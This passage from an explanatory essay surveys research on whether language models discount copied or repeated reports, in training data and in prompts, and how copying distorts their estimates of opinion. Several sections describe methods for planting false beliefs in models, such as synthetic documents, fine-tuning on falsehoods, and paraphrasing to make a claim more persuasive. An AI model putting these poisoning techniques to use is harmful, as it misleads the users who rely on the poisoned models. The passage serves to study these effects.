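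The curve bends upward everywhere, so this is its only minimum. With more than two answers, the best probability for each is again its share of the passages, regardless of who wrote them.

Training also penalizes a model for discounting copies. If the model gave the boiler room a probability of 1/4, matching the boiler room's share of the copy families, its total penalty on the 34 articles would be 43.8 (using natural logarithms). At 31/34, the penalty would be 10.1. The probability 31/34 is right for predicting what an article says and wrong only if taken as an answer about the fire.

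The rule applies separately to each context that the model can tell apart. Suppose that 20 of the 31 articles name the agency before they mention the room, and that editors cut the credit from the other 11. When the agency's name comes first, the best probability for the boiler room is 1. Without the name, it is 11/14, or 0.79, because the three street reporters' articles also lack an agency credit. We can't use the rule to predict how the model will answer a user who asks about the fire, because the question resembles neither kind of article.

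### When real models follow the count

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, wrote two biographies for each of 1,000 invented people, identical except for one fact, such as the person's university. They trained models on both versions in equal amounts. After further training on these and other biographies, GPT-2 XL spread its probability over competing answers, while a version trained on only one biography per person became almost certain of its answer. We would expect this difference if the model counted how often each answer appeared, although the result does not show that it split its probability evenly.

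In other cases the model can learn something from the rest of the corpus that favors one answer. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem, and in another the errors were random. Krestnikov calculated the correct solution's share of the combined probability of that solution and every wrong one that the error-generating program could have produced. This share would be 50 percent if the model only counted how often correct and wrong solutions appeared.

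| Model size (parameters) | Consistent false rule | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| 12 million | 48.3% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 48.1% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 49.3% | 59.0% |

(The middle column covers only problems whose solutions were equally long, because shorter texts get more probability.)

The low figures for random errors show limited capacity rather than a preference for false answers. In a related test with no false answers in the corpus, the smallest model still put about a third of the probability on answers it had never seen. The largest model had learned enough arithmetic from other problems to favor the correct solution over random errors. A consistent false rule is about as easy to learn as the true one, so the model favored whichever appeared more often. It preferred false solutions in 72 percent of comparisons when they made up 60 percent of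 the corpus, and in 90 percent when they made up 80 percent. Krestnikov could not explain one exception, a false rule that altered only the first multiplication, where the model preferred the correct solution 56 percent of the time.

Authors who err independently often make different mistakes, so a true claim can be the most common answer even if most authors are wrong. With four random errors for every correct solution, correct solutions made up 20 percent of the total, but the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one 36 percent. Copying a mistake removes this protection, because the copies all repeat the same wrong answer.

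Arithmetic is a favorable case, though, because a model can work out the right answer from other problems. An isolated fact, such as which room a fire started in, doesn't follow from any general rule. When pages copy an error about such a fact, the model has little to correct it with except the pages that contradict it.

### Signs of a reliable source

A model might give careless copies less weight if it could learn which texts are reliable. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Formality is Favored* that when training texts conflict, models learn faster from formal writing with few spelling errors and favor its claims. Models tended to favor features that marked a text as consistent with most of the data, and the researchers could create or remove a preference by changing that consistency. This tendency could reduce the influence of spam, but if copying created the majority, a model might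 learn to favor whatever style the copies share.

In other experiments, the source of a claim made little difference. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that all supported one false claim, such as that professionals bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, or removing them altogether, did not change how fully the model adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests. Because the documents all agreed, there was no conflict that comparing sources could resolve, which may explain why this result differs from the 2024 one.

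Warning a model that a claim is false may not stop it from believing the claim. A news report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, describes models that kept affirming claims from documents presented as fictitious or as coming from a debunked conspiracy website. Even with specific corrections, such as "Actually, Noah Lyles won the 100m gold", the average belief rate across six false claims was 39.9 percent. Sources matter more when a model reads them side by side in a prompt, but Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that repeating a less credible source can still reverse a model's preference for a more credible one.

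### Training that contradicts what a model already knows

The counting rule describes a model that has minimised its penalty over the whole corpus. In practice, a model trains on the passages in some order, and developers often update a finished model with new text. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) studied what happens when the new text contradicts the old.

The researchers used four versions of the model Qwen2.5, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 52 questions that each had a true answer and a plausible false one. For example, hockey players hit a puck, but the false passages said they hit a ball. The passages imitated news, encyclopedia entries, forum posts, social media and academic writing. The researchers varied the share of false passages and trained each model for 12,000 steps.

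| Share of passages that were false | Share of the model's answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

Throughout, another 25 to 35 percent of answers typically matched neither alternative. The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50 to 100 percent false passages, but at 50 percent the figure was about half that.

The right-hand column counts answers, so it does not directly test the formula, which predicts probabilities. A model that always gives its most probable answer switches completely to the false answer when that answer's probability passes one half. This may partly explain why the models' answers often flipped abruptly during training, after long stretches without change.

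The results show that the order of exposure matters. The models' original training presumably contained "puck" in this sense far more often than the new passages contained "ball". Yet with only false passages, the models' preferences visibly shifted after about 1,000 steps, which at four passages per step is fewer than 80 passages per question. A count over all their training text would not predict such a fast change. But the new training text contained only passages about these questions, so a normal update, in which the same falsehoods are scattered among millions of other pages, would probably have a weaker effect.

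The false answers from later in training are weaker evidence of a changed belief, because some may reflect general damage to the model. Early in training, the models could produce coherent explanations for their false answers, such as that helium has four protons. Later, they still gave the false answers, but their explanations broke down into repeated fragments and their performance on a test of common sense fell sharply.

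The study varied the share of false passages, and every false passage about hockey in effect restated one invented answer. So a single source, reworded often enough, can displace a well-known fact. The study did not compare copies with independent sources, so it doesn't show whether the same number of passages from several sources would displace the fact faster.

Later fine-tuning can change which answer a model gives. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) summarizes evidence that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, mostly changes how often the model does things it could already do. If that holds for facts, rewards could make a model more likely to give a true answer that it now gives only occasionally. But someone would have to know which answer to reward, and that is uncertain when a claim rests on copied reports.

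### Remembering a wording

A model may be able to recite a sentence, answer a question with the claim the sentence makes, or treat that claim as certain. It can do one of these without the others, and most research on duplicates measures only whether the model can recite the text.

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much altered copies of a passage add to a model's memorization of it. They inserted invented 100-token passages and altered copies of them into the training text of four models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. Then they tested how well a program could tell, from a model's probabilities, which passages were in the training text. They repeated the test with exact copies so they could express the effect of an altered copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact one.

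| Altered copy | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 15 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.43 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

A passage with 15 tokens replaced at random is garbled, but it strengthened the model's memory of the original more than any paraphrase did. The paraphrases that helped most kept the most four-token sequences from the original. This kind of memory therefore depends mainly on shared wording, and much less on shared meaning.

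Suppose ten newspapers used GPT-4o to reword the agency's warehouse story. Their versions would help a model memorise the agency's text about as much as 3.4 exact copies would. But all ten still say that the fire started in the boiler room, so they may count as ten copies of that claim. Documents can also share wording without repeating a claim. The near-copies that Shilov and colleagues found in SlimPajama, a deduplicated training corpus, included Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow one template and change only the name and a few details.

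Copies of a sentence in a real corpus can have surprisingly little detectable effect on a model. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted exact copies of sentences from six classic novels in the training data of two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Pythia. A test that used OLMo-2's penalty to tell real sentences from ones absent from its corpus did no better when the sentences had a hundred times more copies. It scored 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99 and 0.57 for 100 to 999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

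Some sentences are easier to predict than others, so Nik Khah also compared the two model families on the same 747 sentences. If copies matter, the family whose corpus contained a sentence more often should predict it more easily. Within each novel, the correlation between the difference in copies and the difference in penalty was −0.08 for models of about 7 billion parameters. This has the expected sign but explains less than 1 percent of the variation. For models of about 13 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.07, which could be due to chance.

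Famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, scored 0.83. The number of copies may explain this score, but these lines are famous in both corpora, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of copies from that of whatever else makes a line famous. The test covered only twelve lines. A model may also learn a famous line partly from reworded versions and discussions, which a count of exact copies misses.

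The two studies are compatible. Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of altered copies relative to exact ones, in passages from a recent round of the models' training. Nik Khah measured the absolute effect of ordinary sentences in corpora of hundreds of billions of words or more. A thousand copies can be a tiny part of such a corpus, and memorising an ordinary sentence does little to improve a model that already predicts English well.

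*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared Pythia's predictions with the frequencies of five-word sequences on Wikipedia. The correlation was 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion, which suggests that larger models depend less on frequent word sequences. Deduplicating the training text also weakened the correlation, mainly in the smaller models.

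None of these results shows that repetition has little effect on the claims a model learns. A model can learn that Ahab hunts a white whale without predicting any particular sentence of *Moby Dick* unusually well, because thousands of summaries and essays state the same fact in other words.

### Recalling a claim and being confident in it

A researcher can test recall by asking a question in wording that did not occur in training. Testing confidence requires further checks, such as whether the model keeps its answer when challenged and uses the claim in other tasks. The probability the model assigns to the next word is a poor substitute for these tests. Jacobs and Grobol compared Pythia with people completing the same sentences, and Pythia assigned a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three quarters of the people chose.

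Slocum and colleagues found that repeating a claim affects a model's recall of it differently from the model's confidence in it. They trained models on sets of 40,000 documents supporting a false claim, ranging from paraphrases of a single description to many kinds of document. Greater diversity made little difference to how the models answered direct questions, but it made them much more likely to use the claim in indirect tasks. One such task was estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, where the claim implied hotter ovens that would wear out sooner.

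All the documents supporting a claim were based on one invented description. A reader who knew this would count them as one source, and would be no more confident after reading the varied documents than after reading the paraphrases. But the model integrated the claim more deeply when the documents were varied, probably because they showed the claim applied in more situations. Judging by these tests, a rumor that bloggers retell in many forms could have more influence than one they paste unchanged.

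The number of different documents mattered less for plausible claims. When the researchers kept the amount of training fixed and repeated a smaller set of documents, the models adopted plausible claims about as often as they did with the larger set. For one implausible claim, using 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 cut the adoption rate from 80 to 50 percent.

One model also recalled a claim without full confidence in it. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

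### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to keep the number of passages fixed and vary only the number of independent sources behind them. Churina and colleagues varied the share of false passages, Krestnikov varied the pattern of the errors, and Slocum and colleagues varied the documents but kept a single source.

The missing experiment could use several thousand invented fires. Each fire would have twelve passages, nine naming one room and three naming another, and only the number of sources behind them would change. If each source is right 65 percent of the time, the two rooms are equally likely at the start and copies add nothing, the correct probabilities are as follows:

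| Sources behind the nine passages | Sources behind the three passages | Probability from counting passages | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

A model that counts passages would give the same answer in every row. One that discounts copies would move toward the last column.

Wording is the main thing to control, because independent reports vary more than copies do, and the cake experiments show that variety alone can deepen a model's belief. The researchers would therefore have to reword the copies until they varied as much as the independent reports, and match the passages for length, style and number of details. They would also need to assign fires to the four conditions at random, shuffle the passages and mix them with ordinary text.

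The text must also contain some clue to the copying, since no reader could discount copies that look exactly like independent reports. One version of the experiment could credit the agency in each copy. Another could omit the credit but have the copies share a minor error, such as the wrong name for the owner. A third version, the control, would contain no clues, so a model that stayed at 0.75 there would not be failing.

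Finally, training has to reward the model for telling copied reports from independent ones. As the warehouse calculation showed, a model that discounts copies gets a higher penalty on the articles, and discounting lowers its penalty only if other passages depend on what really happened. The training text could therefore include official findings for some of the fires, perhaps as part of a simulated news stream. From those fires, a model could learn that findings agree with independent reports more often than with heavily copied ones. The researchers would then test it on fires without a finding.

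For each fire, they would measure whether the model can complete a passage word for word, which room it names when asked a new question, and how confident it is. They would judge confidence by the probability it gives and by a practical task, such as advising an insurer where to look first. They should repeat the measurements after fine-tuning and with models of several sizes, because a small model may be unable to connect a credit in one passage with a finding in another.

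## Do models discount copies when they read them?

Researchers have run part of the missing experiment by putting the reports in a prompt instead of in training text. They write the reports themselves, so they know which ones are copies, and they can change the number of sources while keeping everything else the same. In a real training corpus nobody knows which reports are copies, and each variation would require training another model.

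A result from a reading test may not carry over to training. A model that has three reports in one prompt can compare them word for word, and it can be asked whether their claim is true. During training, the same reports are scattered among millions of other pages, and the model only has to predict their wording. A model might therefore discount copies in a prompt and still have absorbed a copied claim from its training data.

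### How people treat a repeated source

Psychologists have run similar tests on people. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments. In one, as described in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025), participants read news articles about a claim, such as that a new tax policy would boost economic growth. Some participants read articles that each cited a different expert, and others read articles that all cited the same one. Both groups ended up equally confident in the claim, even when participants had just stated that agreement among independent sources was more believable.

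Later studies found some discounting. Using mock social media posts, Alister and colleagues found a small average preference for independent experts, but only 23 percent of participants showed it consistently. In a 2022 study by Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes, independent sources were more persuasive only when the materials strongly emphasized their independence. Some participants explained that an expert cited in so many articles must be especially credible. Coady would accept this reasoning if the journalists who wrote the articles were good judges of experts, though it could not justify giving one expert as much weight as several.

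These studies typically showed people only three or four supporting reports, but Connor Desai and colleagues used up to ten. Participants first saw one post in favor of genetically modified crops and one against, then three rounds of three more posts in favor. Each post came from a different news outlet. One group saw a new expert each time, and the other saw the same expert in varied wording. Confidence rose about equally in both groups through the first round, then kept rising in the group that saw new experts and leveled off in the other. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, had the same result.

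So people discount a single source once the repetition becomes obvious, but they do so late. The first three repeats still raised participants' confidence, even though they cited an expert the participants had already seen. The experiments covered only one topic. The researchers also excluded participants who misremembered how many experts there had been, so less attentive readers might discount less.

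The discount disappears when the repeats are scattered. In the experiments in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* (Pillai and Fazio, 2024), participants saw 24 news headlines three times each in random order, then rated these and 12 new headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). New headlines averaged 3.66, headlines shared three times by one person averaged 3.81, and headlines shared by three people averaged 3.79. The result was the same when the three people used different wording.

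Participants had barely kept track of the sources. On average, they estimated that 1.9 people had shared the headlines that came from one person, and that 2.1 people had shared the headlines that came from three. Even the one-third of participants who best remembered the sources rated the two kinds equally. These experiments are not evidence about models, which learn by a different process. But training scatters copies in a similar way, so the experiments are a reason to be careful about applying the results of side-by-side tests to training.

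### Four models as fact-checkers

Metales and colleagues tested whether models accept a claim more readily when several outlets print the same report. They used claims about invented people (for example, that Ta Tasken was born in Lima) so that the models could not already know the answer. They prompted each model to act as a careful fact-checker, listed the reports with the names of invented outlets, and asked whether the claim was true or false. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

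| Model | One report | Three copies | Five copies | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 55% | 44% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 78% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 86% | 85% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so the figures measure how persuasive the reports were. People can reasonably disagree about how much to trust a single report about a stranger, but identical copies of the report should not change that level of trust.

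Copies changed the two small models' answers a great deal. Going from one report to three copies switched Llama 3.2 from "false" to "true" on 52 of the 80 claims and phi4 on 55, and neither model switched the other way on any claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim after one report, so copies could not raise its acceptance rate much. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to "true" on 22 claims and to "false" on 12, a difference that could be due to chance.

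However, the true-or-false format hid much of the effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the prompt also allowed "unsure", the model answered "true" for 11 percent of the claims after one report and 59 percent after three copies, and "unsure" for the rest. The increase was larger for phi4, which went from 33 to 96 percent.

Both small models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. The longer prompt may explain this for Llama 3.2, whose acceptance also fell, to 40 percent, when the researchers mixed three copies with seven unrelated reports. In the same control, phi4 accepted 93 percent of claims. Some of phi4's answers reached the length limit before giving a verdict, and Metales and colleagues counted these as rejections. Excluding them, its acceptance with ten copies would be 61 percent, which is still a decline. The experiment does not show whether phi4 responded to the suspicious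 uniformity of the reports or to something else about the prompt.

Copies had less influence when a claim contradicted a well-known fact. Three copies raised acceptance of such falsehoods from 7 to 24 percent in phi4 and from 6 to 16 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Acceptance of true updates to well-known facts rose by similarly small amounts, so the models were resisting change in general rather than detecting falsehoods.

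### Outlets, wording and stated provenance

When all three copies carried the same outlet's name, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims, compared with 71 percent when the names differed, so it was responding to the number of outlets. phi4 accepted 62 percent when the names matched, which is between its rates for one report and for copies from three outlets. Counting outlets works for a website that posts one story three times, but fails for agency stories, because each reprint appears under a different newspaper's name.

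Copies were less persuasive when attributed to well-known outlets than to invented ones. When the researchers attributed three identical reports to Reuters, AP and BBC News, phi4 accepted 55 percent of the claims and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 50 percent. Rival news organizations seldom publish identical sentences independently, so some suspicion would be reasonable.

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim when the three reports used different words, and 76 percent of claims when the reports were identical. The prompt gave no other sign that the reports were independent. Someone who wanted this model to accept a false claim would do better to paraphrase it than to repeat it word for word.

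The researchers also tried stating where the reports came from. In one version, a note under the reports explained that they were all reprints of one wire story and therefore "one source, not 3". In another, a table listed the same original story beside each outlet, with no instruction about how to count the reports.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note | Three copies with the table |
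|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 42% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 1% |

A model that counted sources correctly would return to its acceptance rate for one report. phi4 hardly responded to either version, and Llama 3.2 responded only to the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell far below that rate. With the note, it accepted none of the true claims about invented people either, so the note worked as a warning against the claim. A false note saying that the copies were independent had no significant effect on any model.

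When the prompt allowed "unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that answer for every claim with the note and for 89 percent of the claims after a single report without the note, so it treated three reprints almost as one source. Much of its apparent overreaction came from being forced to choose between true and false, though a news service that used such a model to filter claims would still have blocked true stories.

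The note had a weaker effect on reworded reports. When it described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate fell from 100 percent to 36 percent. The other three models' rates did not fall significantly.

### Newer models and exact probabilities

Shao and colleagues tested models on the two-source problem described earlier, in which each source issues three reports on a yes-or-no question. The prompt gave the prior probability, the reliability of the reports, how the sources produced them and which source issued each one. The model had to state the probability that the answer was yes. Shao and colleagues could calculate the right degree of belief from the information in the prompt, whereas Metales and colleagues could only compare one condition with another.

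Shao and colleagues used 2,976 cases, with 744 at each of four levels of dependence. The levels ranged from 0 (all reports are independent) to 1 (a source's later reports add nothing).

Two of the models solved the problem almost perfectly. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact probability in 2,974 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 2,975. They gave repeated reports full weight when the reports were independent, partial weight when they were partly dependent, and none when they were redundant.

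Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, overcounted at every level of dependence. At full dependence, it gave three agreeing reports from one source the weight of about 2.9 independent reports, when the correct weight is 1. GPT-6 Luna instead repeated the prior probability in more than half of its answers, so it gave too little weight to evidence of any kind. Two open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, gave three fully dependent reports the weight of about 3.4 and 5.5 independent ones, respectively.

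The researchers then added an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. The table shows how this changed the average squared difference from the exact probability.

| Dependence | Opus 5.5 and Sol, no instruction | Opus 5.5 and Sol, count once | Haiku 5.5, no instruction | Haiku 5.5, count once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | 0.0441 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 |
| 0.3 | about 0 | 0.0230 | 0.0185 | 0.0251 |
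| 0.6 | about 0 | 0.0123 | 0.0221 | 0.0126 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0312 | 0.0010 |

Opus 5.5 and Sol followed the instruction in every case, so they lost about as much accuracy as the earlier calculation for this rule predicts. Their typical error with independent reports rose from almost nothing to about 21 percentage points. Haiku 5.5 followed it in most cases. It lost accuracy when the reports were independent or nearly so, but its typical error fell from about 18 percentage points to 3 when they were fully dependent. Luna rarely followed the rule, but the instruction moved some of its answers away from the prior, which reduced its error when the reports were independent.

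A gentler note said that a copy or rewording adds no information, that different reports from one source may add some, and that the reader should avoid counting too much or too little. This note avoided the damage, and Opus 5.5 and Sol remained almost exactly right. But it barely reduced Haiku 5.5's error at full dependence, which the blunt instruction had nearly eliminated. The best instruction depends on whether a model overcounts without one and on how dependent the reports are.

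Wording also had almost no effect on Opus 5.5 and Sol. In another test, Shao and colleagues replaced one report with a new report, an exact copy or a paraphrase. Both models changed their answers by the correct amount for a new report, and their answers for copies and paraphrases differed by at most 0.0006. Gemini 2.5 Pro had accepted more claims when the wording varied, but its prompts did not state where the reports came from, whereas Shao and colleagues' prompts gave the origin of every report.

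Their cases resemble exam questions more than news. To make them slightly more realistic, the researchers reran 998 of the cases, describing the dependence in words instead of giving exact figures. Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had done so in all 998 with the exact figures. Both still gave agreeing reports less weight when the dependence was stronger. At a dependence of 0.3, Opus 5.5 gave three agreeing reports the weight of 1.86 independent ones, when the exact figure is 1.70. The two models evidently do not need a complete formula to discount dependent reports, although the researchers added this test after seeing the main results.

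### Repeating a calculator's answer

A third group of tests repeated one message from one tool. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave nine models arithmetic problems along with a wrong answer from a tool, such as 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 (the correct answer is 127). They then showed the same message two, four or eight times in a row.

They measured how far the messages shifted the log odds of the wrong answer against the right one. If a model treated the messages as independent, eight of them would shift the log odds about eight times as far as one.

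| Model | One message | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.5 | 16.5 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.0 | 25.6 | 23.8 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.7 | 45.6 | 47.0 | 46.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.6 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 22.6 | 25.2 | 26.9 | 28.6 |

Four of the nine models moved less after eight messages than after one, and another four moved only 4 to 12 percent further. Gemma 4 E4B had the largest increase, at 27 percent, but this is still far less than it would be if the model counted every message.

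One possible explanation is that the first message had already persuaded the models completely. A shift of 15.5 multiplies the odds by about five million, so later messages may have had little further effect. Another test by Kawada and Kellis makes this less likely. They followed the tool's message with a different message, such as a sentence from the user. Their estimates imply that when two equally strong messages agreed, the second still had about 30 to 60 percent of the effect it would have had alone. The models therefore discounted exact repeats more than other messages that agreed.

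Ignoring repeats did not protect the models from the first message, and removing copies cannot help a model that already accepts claims from a single unverified source. Qwen3 4B adopted 92 percent of the wrong answers in one set, which were chosen without regard to the mistakes it usually makes. In the fact-checking test, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93 percent of the claims after just one report.

### Why the tests disagree

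The calculator and fact-checking results seem to conflict, but the tests used different kinds of repetition. Kawada and Kellis repeated one message from one tool, and running a calculator twice obviously adds no evidence. Metales and colleagues printed the same sentence under several outlets' names, which looks more like confirmation. When they put one name on all three copies, Llama 3.2 stopped accepting the claims, much as the models in the calculator test disregarded repeats. phi4 still accepted them, so the difference in names explains only part of the conflict.

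Stating the provenance helped some models but not others. Opus 5.5 and Sol used it almost perfectly, Gemini 2.5 Pro used it mainly as a reason for doubt, and phi4 ignored it. Newer and larger models generally did better, although Haiku 5.5, a newer model, counted fully dependent reports almost as if they were independent. The studies used different tasks, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of age or size.

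Whether a model can reason before answering probably matters too. Shao and colleagues let Opus 5.5 and Sol reason first but switched this off for Haiku 5.5 and Luna. Haiku could still write out some working in its answer. When a later version of the prompt asked for only the answer, Haiku came within 0.001 of the exact probability in 75 of 998 cases, down from 375. Metales and colleagues allowed only short answers and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro its smallest reasoning budget, so their results may understate what that model can do.

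Recognizing that reports share a source also doesn't guarantee giving them the right weight. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* tested these two abilities separately on medical reports from the same clinical trial. According to Shao and colleagues' summary, models that recognized the shared trial did not always take this into account when weighing the evidence. The participants who called independent agreement more believable and then ignored the distinction made a similar mistake.

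A model that does well when told where each report came from may not be able to work that out for itself. A reader of the 34 warehouse articles would have to infer it from clues such as an agency credit, a repeated quotation or a shared misspelling. The fact-checking test gave its models single sentences with none of these clues, while Shao and colleagues labeled every report. Neither study tested whether a model like Opus 5.5 would notice that 31 ordinary news articles had come from one phone call.

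## Does copied text mislead models about what experts or the public believe?

Someone may ask a model what share of economists, or of Americans, support a policy. Thirty reprints of one economist's column still express one economist's opinion, so a model that counts each reprint as a different person's opinion can get the share badly wrong.

### Scoring an estimate of opinion

Suppose a survey finds that a share *p*_j of people give answer *j*, and a model puts that share at *q*_j. Two numbers describe how far off the model is:

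error = ½ Σ |*q*_j − *p*_j|

exaggeration = *q*_m − *p*_m,

where *m* is the survey's most popular answer. The error is the share of people who would have to change their answers to make the model right. If the survey splits 60 to 40 and the model says 75 to 25, the error is 15 points and the exaggeration is +15. If the model says 45 to 55, the error is again 15 points but the exaggeration is −15. For answers on a scale, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", researchers often use the *earth mover's distance*, which also counts how far along the scale people would have to move.

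A low error does not prove that a model has learned anything about a group. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared one open model's stated percentages with the answers of 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. Mongolia had the second-lowest error, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly, and so were the model's stated percentages.

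### An invented example

Suppose 60 of 100 experts hold opinion A and 40 hold opinion B. Each writes one statement, and websites copy some statements more than others.

| Copying | Pages per A statement | Pages per B statement | Pages for A | Pages for B | A's share of pages | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors the majority | 10 | 2 | 600 | 80 | 88% | +28 |
| Even | 5 | 5 | 300 | 200 | 60% | 0 |
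| Favors the minority | 2 | 10 | 120 | 400 | 23% | −37 |

In the second row every statement appears five times and the shares are still right. Only the ratio between the two sides matters:

odds of A among pages = odds of A among experts × (pages per A statement / pages per B statement).

In the first row, this is 1.5 × 5, or 7.5 to 1. The minority would look as large as the majority if it had only 1.5 times as many pages per statement.

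The three rows also show why one score is not enough. The average exaggeration is only −3 points, because the first and third rows nearly cancel, but the average error is 22 points. A researcher who looked only for exaggerated majorities would conclude that copying hardly mattered.

A model that predicted the next statement would give A a probability equal to its share of the pages, as derived earlier. A model that answers a question about what the experts believe may do better. If one page in the corpus reports a survey of them, the model could repeat that result however many pages favor A.

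### People misjudge each other too

According to *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026), 80 to 90 percent of Americans underestimate public support for climate policy, often by 20 percentage points or more. One proposed cause is that news media give opponents too much space, which would resemble the third row of the table. But the researchers who documented the misperception found no clear evidence that coverage as a whole leaned toward critics.

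A 2009 survey found that philosophers, too, had quite inaccurate beliefs about their colleagues' opinions. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) ran a similar survey of researchers who work on language software, and suggested that social media and a few dominant voices might lead a field to misjudge what its own members believe.

A model can therefore learn two different numbers from text, the share of people who hold an opinion and the share that others think hold it. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tested models on the second. It gave them each country's actual level of support and had them predict what people there think others believe. Success at this task doesn't show that a model has learned the actual level, since the prompt contained it.

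### Playing respondents or predicting the result

Researchers use two main methods to get a model's estimate of what share of a group holds each opinion. In the first, they tell the model to answer as a member of the group, then either collect many answers or read the probability it gives to each one. In the second, they ask it directly what percentage of the group would choose each option. The two methods give very different results.

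Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared two ways of using GPT-4o mini to estimate survey answers. They used 84 political questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 American adults, whom they divided into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. For each question and group, the model played a respondent twenty times and separately stated the whole distribution of answers once. The stated distribution was closer to the survey in 77 percent of the 1,680 cases. Its average error was 0.09, compared with about 0.2 for the played respondents, measured as an earth mover's distance from 0 to 1.

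Most of the difference came from exaggerated agreement. The played respondents often gave the same answer all twenty times, and the standard deviation of their answers was on average 0.42 lower than that of real people. The stated distributions were slightly too spread out, with a standard deviation 0.04 too high. When a group was almost unanimous, the played respondents sometimes came closer to the real answers than the stated distributions did.

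The model's training data ended seven months after the survey's publication, so it may have included summaries of the results. Those summaries would have helped the model most when it had to state percentages.

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, studied much smaller groups. ("Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose opinions people adopt.) GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 played members of 395 American subgroups, each defined by sex, race, education and religion. The questions, on abortion and unauthorized immigrants, came from a 2020 election survey. The table shows how many subgroups had more than 95 percent of members choosing the same answer.

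| Source of answers | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 40% | nearly 100% |

The smallest Llama model was nearly unanimous in only 30 percent of subgroups on abortion, fewer than the real respondents.

The survey figures for agreement are probably too high because the subgroups were small. The survey had about 6,500 respondents in 395 subgroups, an average of about 16 people each, and a subgroup with only one respondent is automatically unanimous. The larger models therefore probably exaggerated agreement by more than the table shows.

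They also sometimes misidentified the most common answer. About half of the survey's respondents thought that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion, and GPT-4 favored that answer when its persona specified only sex. Li and colleagues then described the population more accurately by specifying all four characteristics and combining the subgroups in their true proportions. GPT-4's leading answer became that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger, which only 23 percent of respondents had chosen.

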